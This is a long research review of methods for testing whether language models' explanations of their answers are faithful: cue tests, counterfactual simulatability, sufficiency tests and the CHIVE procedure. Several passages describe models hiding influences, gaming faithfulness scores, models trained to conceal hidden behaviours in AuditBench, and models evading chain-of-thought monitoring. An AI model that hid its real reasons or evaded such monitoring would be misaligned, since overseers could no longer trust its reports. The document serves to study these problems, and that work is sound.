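An explanation that repeats the whole input has perfect recall but doesn't show which parts mattered. Both combined scores reveal this problem, because the geometric mean is zero and phi is undefined when an explanation leaves nothing out. The terse explainer scores well above the first explainer on phi but just below it on the geometric mean. Random mentions also get a geometric mean of 0.50, so a score slightly above that may mean very little.

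The same problem arises when researchers try to make models mention cues more often. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports an attempt to do this by altering models' internal activity. Before the intervention, the models chose the cued option between 41 and 71 percent of the time, so on many questions the cue probably played no part. If a model says that such a cue influenced its answer, its rate of mentions goes up but its explanation becomes less faithful.

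### The correlational tests

Siegel and colleagues introduced the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) in 2024 to prevent models from scoring well by repeating the input. It measures how far an edit to the input moves the model's probabilities, not only whether the top answer changes. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities before and after the edit. If an edit moves a model from 90 percent "yes" to 60 percent "yes", the distance is 0.3, although the answer is still "yes". The CCT is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the edit.

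Many companies do not reveal their models' probabilities, so Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) proposed the phi-CCT, which uses only whether the answer changed, in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations*. The phi-CCT is the phi coefficient from the example, so the explanation there has a phi-CCT of 0.20. Across their experiments, the phi-CCT accounted for 92 percent of the variation in the CCT, while recall alone accounted for 9 percent.

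The researchers tested 75 models, from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of common-sense questions. For each set they made 20,000 edits by inserting a random adjective or adverb, after another model had filtered out the least natural sentences. One question described an old man sweeping the ground and someone entering a building, and asked whether this implied that the man was outdoors. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", Qwen2.5-72B's probability of answering "yes" rose from 0.2 to 93.8 percent. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the colour. Few people would have guessed that the colour mattered, so the test has to change the input and run the model again.

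Short explanations scored better on both correlational tests, mainly because influential edits were rare. On one set of questions, only 1.4 percent of edits changed Qwen's answer. If influential edits were that rare in the example, the explainer's phi would fall from 0.20 to 0.06, even though it would distinguish them from harmless edits just as well, with the same recall (75 percent) and specificity (50 percent). Phi scores are therefore comparable only between tests in which a similar share of edits changes the answer.

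Siegel and colleagues address this problem by asking each model for explanations of several lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive. For each length, they plot recall against the share of harmless edits mentioned, then measure the area under the curve, which they call F-AUROC. F-AUROC is 0.5 for explanations that carry no information and 1 for perfect ones. The first explainer in the table would score 0.63 alone and the terse one 0.65. A single model that could write in both styles on request would score 0.69, because readers could choose between missing fewer influences and getting fewer false alarms.

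**Scale.** Larger models scored better within each family, and models that answered more questions correctly scored better on every measure. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* found a similar trend with a different test, where scores rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. That rate can't continue for many doublings. Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the leading companies' models.

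Siegel and colleagues also suggest a reason to be cautious about their trend. On easy common-sense questions, a capable model probably reaches its answer much as a person would, so an explanation that merely imitates what people say will often be faithful by accident. The trend may not hold when a model has a reason for its answer that people would disapprove of.

Siegel and colleagues prove that a model can get a perfect recall score even if its mentions have nothing to do with what influenced it. Under the same conditions, the expected CCT and phi-CCT are no better than zero, so these two metrics rule out this simplest way of gaming the test. But a model trained to score well could still learn to list words without any reasoning, or to be candid except where people would object to its real reasons.

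The scoring is also crude. It checks only for the inserted word or a close form of it. If the inserted word is "greyish", an explanation that says "grey" might count as mentioning it, but one that says "drab" would not. An explanation that calls the colour irrelevant also counts as mentioning it. Single insertions, like single removals, can miss redundant reasons.

### Training models to report what influenced them

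If a test can score explanations, developers can also use the scores to train models. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model for chains of thought that let a second model predict what the first would do if the input changed.

In the main version, the original question contains a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, which the changed question leaves out. The predictor reads the chain of thought and answer for the original question, then predicts the answer to the changed one. If the prediction is right, the chain of thought counts as faithful. If it is wrong, the model that wrote the chain of thought tries up to ten times to rewrite it so that the cue's influence is clear and the predictor succeeds. The researchers then train the model towards the faithful versions and away from the unfaithful ones. They reward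 it only for making the cue's influence, or lack of influence, predictable, not for ignoring the cue.

In one example, a woman who had eaten her husband's last donut asked whether this was wrong, and the prompt included the user's opinion that it was not. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b called the act minor and answered "no". After training, it argued that most people would condemn the act, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered "no" again. The predictor could now correctly infer that the model would have answered "yes" without the user's opinion.

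Training raised the predictor's score by 35 points on general-knowledge questions with planted cues. The score is the geometric mean of recall and specificity (though it is called "accuracy" in the abstract), so a model could not have gained these points by attributing every answer to the cue. On four other sets of questions, the gains ranged from 31 to 48 points. A predictor given only the answers did not improve, which shows that the gains came from the chains of thought. Describing the test to another model, Qwen3-235B, raised its score by 11 points, compared with 36 for training.

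The method also worked on cues and subjects not covered in training. A smaller model trained on general-knowledge questions went from 0.25 to 0.72 on medical exam questions. Most models became one or two percentage points less accurate at answering the questions themselves.

The results were much weaker on general counterfactuals, where another model rewrote the question, for instance by replacing "most" with "least" or by asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. The predictor's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, even this gain came from answers that had become easier to predict, not from better chains of thought. Training on cues did not improve results on general counterfactuals, and training on general counterfactuals did not improve results on cues.

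Another experiment by Hase and Potts suggests a reason. They moved the cue from the original question to the changed one, so the model had to explain in advance how it would react to a cue that was not in its prompt. The trained model guessed which cue to discuss and was often wrong. A cue planted in the prompt is an obvious candidate for the model to mention, but in a general counterfactual almost any feature of the question might matter, and an explanation that covered them all would be as useless as one that repeats the input.

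Training also largely failed with dissuading cues, which give evidence against an option, such as a comment in the prompt that marks it as incorrect. Training Qwen3-235B on persuading cues raised its score on them from 34 to 72 percent, but training it on dissuading cues raised its score on those only from 53 to 57 percent, not far above the 50 percent for random mentions. The model learned the training examples perfectly but did not generalize to new questions. Hase and Potts suspect that this is related to language models' long-standing difficulty with negation. A model whose explanations reliably acknowledge following a professor's suggestion may therefore still omit a warning that steered it away from the right answer.

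Training might also produce faithful explanations by changing how the model reaches its answers. The donut answer follows two steps, working out the answer without the cue and then saying that the cue overrides it. If the model actually decides this way after training, the explanation is faithful to the trained model but doesn't show how the original model decided.

### Whether the tests lose their signal

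Cue tests work only when cues change the model's answers. As models become better at ignoring bad advice, fewer answers change, and researchers have fewer explanations to score. Mayne and colleagues call this the "vanishing signal problem". Suppose 500 cues change ten answers, and the model mentions the cue in seven of them. The mention rate is 70 percent, but with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 93 percent.

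Anthropic wrote in the system card, a report it published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness" (quoted by Mayne and colleagues).

Cues still influenced more than a quarter of the answers in Young's experiment. Recent Claude models also follow planted cues, although less often than older ones, and less often when the cue points to a wrong answer. Testers can make cues more effective by asking harder questions, because a model that is unsure of its answer is easier to sway. The makers of most leading closed models now show users only a summary of the chain of thought, so when outside researchers find no mention of a cue, the summary may have left it out.

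The objection also applies less to the general procedure than to tests that use misleading cues. However good a model becomes, its answers must depend on something in the input. A perfect diagnostician would still change her diagnosis if the patient's blood pressure were different, and her explanation should reflect that. Inserting random words is a poor way to find such dependencies, because the words rarely affect the answer and often produce odd sentences. Mayne and colleagues instead compare the model's answers on real cases that differ in one or two features.

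Recent system cards contain more about whether people can monitor a model's reasoning than about whether the reasoning is faithful. A chain of thought can omit some influences on the answer and still reveal that a model is cheating on a task. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) reports experiments suggesting that chains of thought may contain enough information for monitoring in practice.

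The latest models may be making this check harder. The card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's chain of thought can be monitored, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In its safety overview for the model, OpenAI says the findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, but concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

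Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on copied answers and on how well the model can control its chain of thought, but none titled "Reasoning faithfulness". Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. This ability could also affect cue tests, because a model that recognizes a planted cue might mention it but omit influences that nobody planted.

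## Testing whether an explanation helps predict the system

A language model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" might explain that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too, and can check by asking. If the model answers "no", its explanation has misled the reader about how it answers such questions.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, built a test around this example. They measure counterfactual simulatability, which is how well people can use an explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions. Unlike a cue test, which covers only the cues that researchers planted, this test covers whatever the explanation implies.

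An explanation can be true and still fail to predict the system's other answers. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered "no".

Chen and colleagues score an explanation in two ways:

- **Simulation precision** is the share of predictions that turn out to be right, counting only the questions for which the explanation implies an answer.
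- **Simulation generality** is one minus the average similarity between those questions. An explanation that applies to very different questions scores higher.

Suppose the related questions are about penguins, sparrows, ostriches and bats. "All birds can fly" implies nothing about bats, so the bat question doesn't count. If the model answers "yes" for sparrows and "no" for penguins and ostriches, the precision is 1/3. If the average similarity between the three remaining questions is 0.6, the generality is 0.4.

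People can disagree about what an explanation implies. One model gave the lifespans of monkeys and humans to explain why monkeys don't outlive us. Some annotators thought this explanation was enough to predict the model's answer about turtles and sharks, while others pointed out that it didn't give those animals' lifespans. Chen and colleagues asked annotators to predict an answer only if the explanation logically implied one, using common sense to fill any gaps.

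On yes-or-no general knowledge questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had an average precision of 80 percent. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83 to 38 percent, so the test can detect bad explanations. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found the explanations (about 0.02).

A precision of 80 percent is hard to interpret without a comparison, because someone who had never seen the explanations might have guessed many of the answers from the questions alone.

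### Measuring what the explanation adds

Mayne and colleagues therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation. For a model that diagnoses heart disease, their procedure works like this:

1. Give the model a patient's details and record its answer and explanation.
2. Find another patient in the same dataset who differs in one or two features, such as age.
3. Show a predictor the first patient, the model's answer and the second patient. Ask how the model will answer for the second patient.
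4. Show the predictor the explanation as well, and ask again.
5. Ask the model about the second patient and score both predictions.
6. Repeat this for many pairs and work out the predictor's accuracy with and without explanations.

The difference between the two accuracies is the simulatability gain. A predictor that is already right 95 percent of the time can gain at most five points, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible. This gives the normalized simulatability gain:

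NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70 to 78 percent, the NSG is 0.08 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.27, which means the explanations removed about 27 percent of the predictor's errors. An NSG of 1 means the predictor makes no errors after reading the explanations, and a negative NSG means they made it less accurate. The measure becomes unstable when the task is easy. One extra percentage point of accuracy adds about 0.03 to the NSG if the predictor starts at 70 percent, but 0.20 if it starts at 95 percent.

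The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. It used 7,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees who quit, personal income, bank marketing and dilemmas for self-driving cars. Five language models, in some cases the same ones being studied, acted as predictors, and the researchers averaged their results.

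Explanations helped for all 18 models. The gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points and the NSG from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. These are five of the models:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
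| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest achievable NSG by running two models many times and always predicting each model's most common answer to a question. The estimate was 78 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 91 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The models' explanations achieved about 35 percent, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

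The score also depends on how readily the predictors expect a change. When the model's answer had stayed the same, predictors without an explanation wrongly expected a change 17 to 39 percent of the time. With an explanation, the rate fell to between 12 and 20 percent. An explanation usually supports the answer it accompanies, so it may help partly by leading predictors to expect the same answer again, even if it gives the wrong reasons. It would be useful to also compare the predictors with a rule that always predicts no change. If the model's answer stayed the same in 80 percent of pairs, this rule would be right 80 percent of the time without any explanation.

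Stronger predictors also gained less from explanations. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were right about 78 to 79 percent of the time without explanations. Their NSG, calculated from their accuracy figures, was about 23 percent, compared with 33 to 36 percent for the three weaker predictors. NSG therefore depends on the predictor as well as the explanation.

A model's confidence in its answer could be a practical sign of how useful its explanation is for prediction. The models rated their confidence in each answer, and explanations for high-confidence answers improved predictions by 11.9 points, compared with 4.5 points for low-confidence ones. Yet the high-confidence answers were not correct more often. When a model reports high confidence, it may be following a clear rule that it can describe, even if the rule is wrong.

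### Explanations that mislead every predictor

All five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation in 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "highly misleading", but the count includes cases where the predictors were already wrong before reading them, so the explanations may not have caused every error.

In the clearest example, a trolley-style dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into people. But with the genders swapped, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving four men, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same after citing a similar principle.

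Both models spared the women each time, which suggests that gender influenced them more than the stated principle did. However, each model answered each version only once. If a model has little preference between the outcomes, its choice may vary from run to run, so a switch could be chance. Repeating both versions 50 times would distinguish a preference for saving women from random choice. Either way, a reader who relied on the principle would have predicted wrongly.

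In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and explained that this was mainly because she was a manager. The explanation didn't mention race or marital status, but the model made the opposite prediction for a Black, divorced woman with the same job, age, hours and education. Because the two women differed in both race and marital status, the pair doesn't show which one mattered.

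Despite such cases, the income data as a whole do not suggest that models mainly hide influences that people would object to. Changes in race, sex or age were no more likely than other changes to produce a highly misleading explanation. Among breast cancer patients, by contrast, a change in radiation therapy made a highly misleading explanation 1.8 times as likely. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to put complicated judgments into words.

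### Whether the models know themselves

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, no matter which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family. They left out predictors related to the model that wrote the explanation.

Averaged by family, the models' own explanations had an NSG of 30 to 36 percent, compared with 28 to 33 percent for the substitutes. The advantage ranged from 1.7 points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 points for GPT-5, and its 95 percent interval was above zero for all five families. A model's own explanations were more useful than even those from stronger models.

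In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a certain employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she was new to the company, while Sonnet's emphasized her low pay and junior position for someone of her age and education. The researchers then described an employee with longer service and a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 switched to "no" and Sonnet stayed with "yes". All five predictors correctly predicted each model's second answer when they had that model's own explanation, and got it wrong when they had the other model's.

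However, a model's own explanations led to only about one more correct prediction per hundred than the substitutes did. The substitutes provided 88 to 95 percent of the benefit. Most of what the predictors learned was reasoning that another capable model would also have given for the same answer.

Mayne and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their inference that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves, and that their explanations contain information nobody could derive from their inputs and outputs. The outside models were explaining their own answers rather than the other model's, and they had not studied how that model answered similar questions. An outsider who had read a few hundred of GPT-5.2's verdicts on employees might have noticed that length of service influenced them.

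The advantage could also come from consistent habits. When GPT-5.2 writes an explanation, it may judge the employee again and give weight to her short service because it usually does. The explanation would then predict the model's later answers without reporting how the model reached the first one. Researchers could test this by starting a new conversation, presenting the model's own answer as another system's, and asking the model to explain it. If that explanation is just as predictive, habit is enough to account for the advantage.

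Models may copy from the reasoning they wrote before answering, but this can't fully explain their advantage, because the Gemma models write no such reasoning and still had one. GPT-5.2 also kept an advantage of 8.9 points over Claude's explanations with its reasoning turned off, though the interval was wide (4.5 to 13.2).

Other evidence suggests that any self-knowledge is limited. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, an earlier paper led by Mayne, asked models to change an input so that their own answer would reverse. Their changes usually worked but were far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest such change, the models typically made one too small to reverse the answer. A model with accurate self-knowledge should be better at identifying where its answer changes.

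### Choosing the questions to predict

These scores depend on which counterfactuals the researcher chooses. For Qwen 3 32B, the NSG fell steadily as Mayne and colleagues raised the maximum number of changed features from one to three to five. An explanation of one patient's diagnosis is less informative about a patient who differs in five features than about one who differs in a single feature.

Changes can also be too small. A test that changes only one feature at a time can't show whether the explanation covers combinations of features, such as high cholesterol affecting the model's prediction only for older patients. Mayne and colleagues compromised by allowing at most two changes.

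A distant counterfactual can also end up testing the model's other knowledge. In an example from Chen and colleagues' work, a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea, and the counterfactual question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the reader must know what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill. An explanation about hummingbirds need not include that, so a wrong prediction is weak evidence against the explanation.

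The new case should also make sense. When Mayne and colleagues tried an existing method that changes one concept at a time, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. To avoid this, they drew their main counterfactuals from real records. They also selected cases with a mix of true outcomes, so that the set didn't contain only healthy patients, for example.

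The NSG also varies by subject. Averaged over all models, it was 42.8 percent for diabetes and only 6.0 percent for the self-driving car dilemmas. On those dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4 percent, so readers would have predicted its choices better without its explanations. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same questions and predictors.

### When an explanation gives away the answer

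Earlier tests often asked readers to predict the answer that the explanation was about. An explanation that begins "The answer is B" makes this easy without giving any reason. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to correct for this in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They say an explanation leaks the answer if a predictor can work out the answer without seeing the question. Leakage doesn't make an explanation bad. By their estimate, even explanations written by people leaked the answer 85 percent of the time on one dataset and 97 percent on another.

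Their score, LAS, is the average of two gains in accuracy, one for the explanations that leak and one for those that don't:

LAS = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations).

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. These raise the predictor's accuracy from 70 to 95 percent, a gain of 25 points. The other 20 lower accuracy from 60 to 50 percent. The overall gain is 18 points, but LAS weights the two groups equally, giving (25 − 10) ÷ 2, or 7.5 points. This keeps a large group of leaking explanations from masking the loss of accuracy in the rest.

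Correcting for explanations that give away the answer can reverse a ranking. On a set of common-sense questions, a predictor was right 92.3 percent of the time with one model's explanations and 90.1 percent with explanations written by people. But the model's explanations had a leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score of −1.3, not clearly different from zero, while the human explanations scored 14.7. Crowd workers' ratings had the same weakness as uncorrected accuracy, because the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

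Mayne and colleagues avoid this kind of leakage by showing the predictor the original answer in both conditions and asking about a different case, so an explanation that restates the original answer adds no information. But an explanation can still reveal the answer to the new question if the two questions overlap, which can easily happen when both are about the same text.

### Free-form answers and other kinds of explanation

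All these examples have a fixed set of possible answers. If a model writes a summary, no reader will predict it word for word, even with a perfect explanation. Chen and colleagues suggested mixing the real output with decoys and asking the reader to pick it out. If the explanation is that the names in a document are important, the decoys should leave out the names. The difficulty of the test depends largely on the decoys.

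*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to news summaries and medical suggestions. Explanations helped people predict the summaries but left much more room for improvement with the medical suggestions. The researchers suggest that the test suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. This fits the problem with the dollar bill, because a reader can't predict medical advice without knowing which facts the model has learned.

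Short answers are easier to score. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked three small models questions about Wikipedia passages and had GPT-5 mini predict their answers to other questions about the same passages. They counted exact matches and measured word overlap. If the model answers "1263" and GPT-5 mini predicts "in 1263", the exact-match score is 0, but the overlap score is 0.67.

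The researchers mainly wanted to compare models' own explanations with feature attributions, which find the influential parts of an input by altering it and watching the output. They put the attributions into words by inserting the most influential sentences or words into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table gives the gain in exact matches over 1,204 pairs of questions, as a range across the three models.

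| Explanation shown to the predictor | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Model's own justification, written after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most influential evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

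The plain sentence template beat the models' own justifications for all three models. Rewriting it more fluently removed most of its benefit, even though the rewriter was told to improve only the wording and add nothing. The rewriter may have dropped details that the predictor needed. Researchers comparing an attribution tool with a model's own explanation should therefore test several wordings of the tool's results before concluding that the tool is worse.

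Part of the large gain from chains of thought remained when the predictor used one model's chain of thought to predict a different model's answers. The predictor gained 24.0 points from Llama's chains of thought when predicting Llama and an average of 18.2 when predicting the other models, so about three quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama. In one example, the new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain of thought already stated that the passage didn't mention such an office, and the predictor correctly switched to "no answer" by reading this, without needing to learn anything about how the model decides.

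Mayne and colleagues found the opposite ranking. For the Qwen 3 models, explanations written for the user had a higher NSG than the chains of thought, which were more than five times as long. Differences between the tasks probably account for much of the disagreement. A fact from a passage can answer several questions about that passage, but in a long deliberation about one patient, the few considerations that would also decide the next case may be hard to find.

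### Whether the explanation is sufficient

An explanation can improve predictions and still leave out something important. Suppose a model calls a patient low-risk only if the patient is under 40 and doesn't smoke, but explains its decisions by age alone. Half of the patients are under 40, and 30 percent of those smoke. The model calls 35 percent of all patients low-risk, so a predictor who always guesses "high-risk" is right 65 percent of the time. A predictor who relies on the explanation is right for all patients 40 or older and 70 percent of the younger ones, or 85 percent overall. The explanation gets a very good NSG of 57 percent even though it omits smoking.

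A test of sufficiency checks whether the stated reasons are enough to produce the answer. The classic version deletes everything in the input except the words the explanation cites, then measures how far the model's probability for its original answer falls. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) writes this drop as s(x) − s(xᴿ), where s is that probability, x is the full input and xᴿ contains only the cited words. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.85, the drop is 0.05, so the cited words were nearly sufficient.

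*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests explanations in which a model names the three factors that most influenced its answer. It removes each factor to see whether the answer changes, then keeps that factor and removes the other changeable information to see whether the answer stays the same. The factors that models named were not reliably the three strongest by either test.

Deleting words doesn't work for an explanation in free text, which may use words that never appear in the input. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, ask instead whether the model would give the same answer to other inputs that fit the explanation. Their test has four steps:

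1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Given the explanation, the same model writes alternative inputs that could have the same explanation.
3. The model answers each alternative input.
4. The researchers compare these answers with the original one, using the model's probabilities for each possible answer.

In the example, the model might invent several patients under 40. If some of them smoke, its verdicts will differ, which shows that age alone doesn't determine the verdict. The researchers don't need to suspect smoking in advance, as they would in a cue test.

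The result depends on which alternatives the model writes. If it writes only non-smokers, every verdict will be "low-risk" and the explanation will pass. Nguyen and colleagues prove that any explanation that doesn't completely determine the answer can be sufficient for one population of inputs and insufficient for another. They let the model write the alternatives because those show which inputs it treats as covered by the explanation. They consider this setting favourable to the model, but still found its explanations generally insufficient.

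Sufficiency was only weakly related to a model's size, accuracy or uncertainty about its answers, so using a bigger or more accurate model may not improve it. Patterns in the models' internal activity did predict which explanations would get the highest and lowest scores, so developers might be able to flag the worst ones automatically.

This test can also make a poor explanation seem sufficient. If a model gives every patient the same verdict, any explanation will seem sufficient. An explanation that repeats the whole input will too, because it leaves nothing to vary. If an explanation states the verdict, the model may invent patients who obviously fit that verdict. Prediction tests handle the first case better, because a predictor who already expects the same verdict every time gains nothing from reading the explanation.

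### Whether predictive value amounts to faithfulness

A high NSG is evidence that explanations are faithful to the model's behaviour, but not that they are faithful to its computation. Neither kind of faithfulness guarantees a high score.

An explanation can be faithful but useless for prediction. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a printout of the model's weights. It describes the computation completely, but no person could use it to predict an answer. A low score may therefore mean that the explanation is too hard to read.

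A prediction can also be wrong because the model behaves erratically. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a language model for an explanation may influence its answer, and that removing a comma can unexpectedly change its output. No account of the model's medical reasoning would predict the effect of removing a comma. Mayne and colleagues reply that a perfectly faithful explanation should report the model's uncertainty, but they never saw an explanation that did.

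An explanation can help people predict a model's output even when it names the wrong cause. Suppose a model relies on whether a patient gets chest pain during exercise, but its explanation cites an abnormal heart tracing. The two often occur together in real patients, so someone who uses the explanation to predict the model's output will usually be right. Counterfactuals drawn from real records preserve this correlation, which makes them realistic but lets the error go unnoticed. Researchers could add some artificial patients who have one sign without the other, though this would introduce a few cases that rarely occur in practice.

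A test that measures influences directly could catch this error. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues measure which parts of the input affect the answer and which affect the explanation, and find that the two often differ. This comparison needs no predictor, but it depends on how well the attribution method measures influence.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) counts a model as self-consistent if its general description of its behaviour, such as which requests about discrimination it refuses, predicts what it does with particular requests. Training could make a model more consistent by improving the description or by changing the behaviour to fit it. Users may welcome either change, but only an improved description shows that the model can report a rule it already had.

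An auditor looking for a rare, dangerous exception can't rely on a high NSG, because NSG is an average. A model could explain its decisions accurately for 99 patients and misleadingly for the hundredth, and its score would barely change. The study also didn't test models that had a reason to hide anything.

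## Comparing explanation tools on behaviour found in ordinary use

Mayne and colleagues used tables of patients and employees in which every possible cause of a verdict is a column. Nobody has a list of possible causes when a language model does something odd in an ordinary conversation. Researchers usually avoid this problem by planting the cause themselves, either as a cue in the prompt or as a behaviour they train into the model.

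Karvonen and colleagues instead collected odd behaviour from real conversations and ran experiments to find what changed it. They then tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity helped a predictor anticipate the results. None did, although similar tools had worked on planted behaviour.

### Why planted behaviour may be too easy

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training a model on narrow material changes its internal activity in ways that are easy to detect, even on the first few words of unrelated text. When researchers add that change back into the model's activity, the model writes text that resembles the training material.

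Anthropic reports that a tool for reading internal activity recovered a secret word from a model that had learned to give hints about the word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. One strategy that works is to look for concepts that are active just before the model replies but aren't mentioned in the conversation.

Results also depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, then trained it further not to confess. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

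Tools that read or alter internal activity raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on versions that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder training against confession. On versions that had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34 percent. After tougher training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with the tools. The best method overall had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue. It raised the success rate from 35.5 to 58.0 percent without using the target's internal activity.

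### How CHIVE works

Karvonen and colleagues call their procedure CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for something unexpected that happens in at least 30 percent of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether a response shows the behaviour.
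3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt 5 to 15 times to test possible causes. After each edit, the model answers another 30 times, and a separate model uses the same yes-or-no question to count how often the behaviour occurs.
4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, from 1 to 10. The evaluation uses only investigations that score at least 8.

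An investigation costs about two dollars. In one, a user had asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`, which computes `Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the first part produces a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives 2 to 11. Gemma usually followed these steps correctly but then said that the result lies between 2 and 9.

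It made this error in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The calculation was the same, so the names must have misled the model. Other edits narrowed down the cause:

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename the parameters `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Rename them `range` and `offset` | 20% |
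| Rename them `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% |
| Add a comment saying what each parameter does | 73% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |

### Why the labels come from the measurements

CHIVE turns these experiments into claims that a predictor can judge. Each claim is that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard claims with changes in between.

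Renaming the parameters `a` and `b` changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim that this edit matters is true. Removing the rest of the script barely changed the rate, so a claim that this removal matters would be false. The false claims are still plausible, because the agent thought each edit was worth trying.

The gap between 15 and 50 points reduces labelling errors caused by chance. When a behaviour occurs about half the time, the difference between two rates, each based on 30 responses, has a standard error of about 13 points. A single cutoff at 30 would therefore mislabel many borderline cases. The researchers reran the edits and dropped the claims they couldn't reproduce, roughly one in ten. They also removed edits that changed several things at once and behaviours with only a vague cause, which left 1,294 of the 4,433 claims about Gemma.

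The agent also writes an explanation of each behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues don't use it as a label, because they expect many of these explanations to be partly wrong. For example, the `randomNum` report lists as "refuted" the idea that Gemma leaves a bug unmentioned to seem helpful. But asking Gemma to look for bugs halved the error rate, so the evidence doesn't rule the idea out. The measured rates remain valid even if the agent misinterprets them, as long as the model counting the errors is accurate.

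### Three tools that turn internal activity into words

A language model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The three tools describe activations in different ways.

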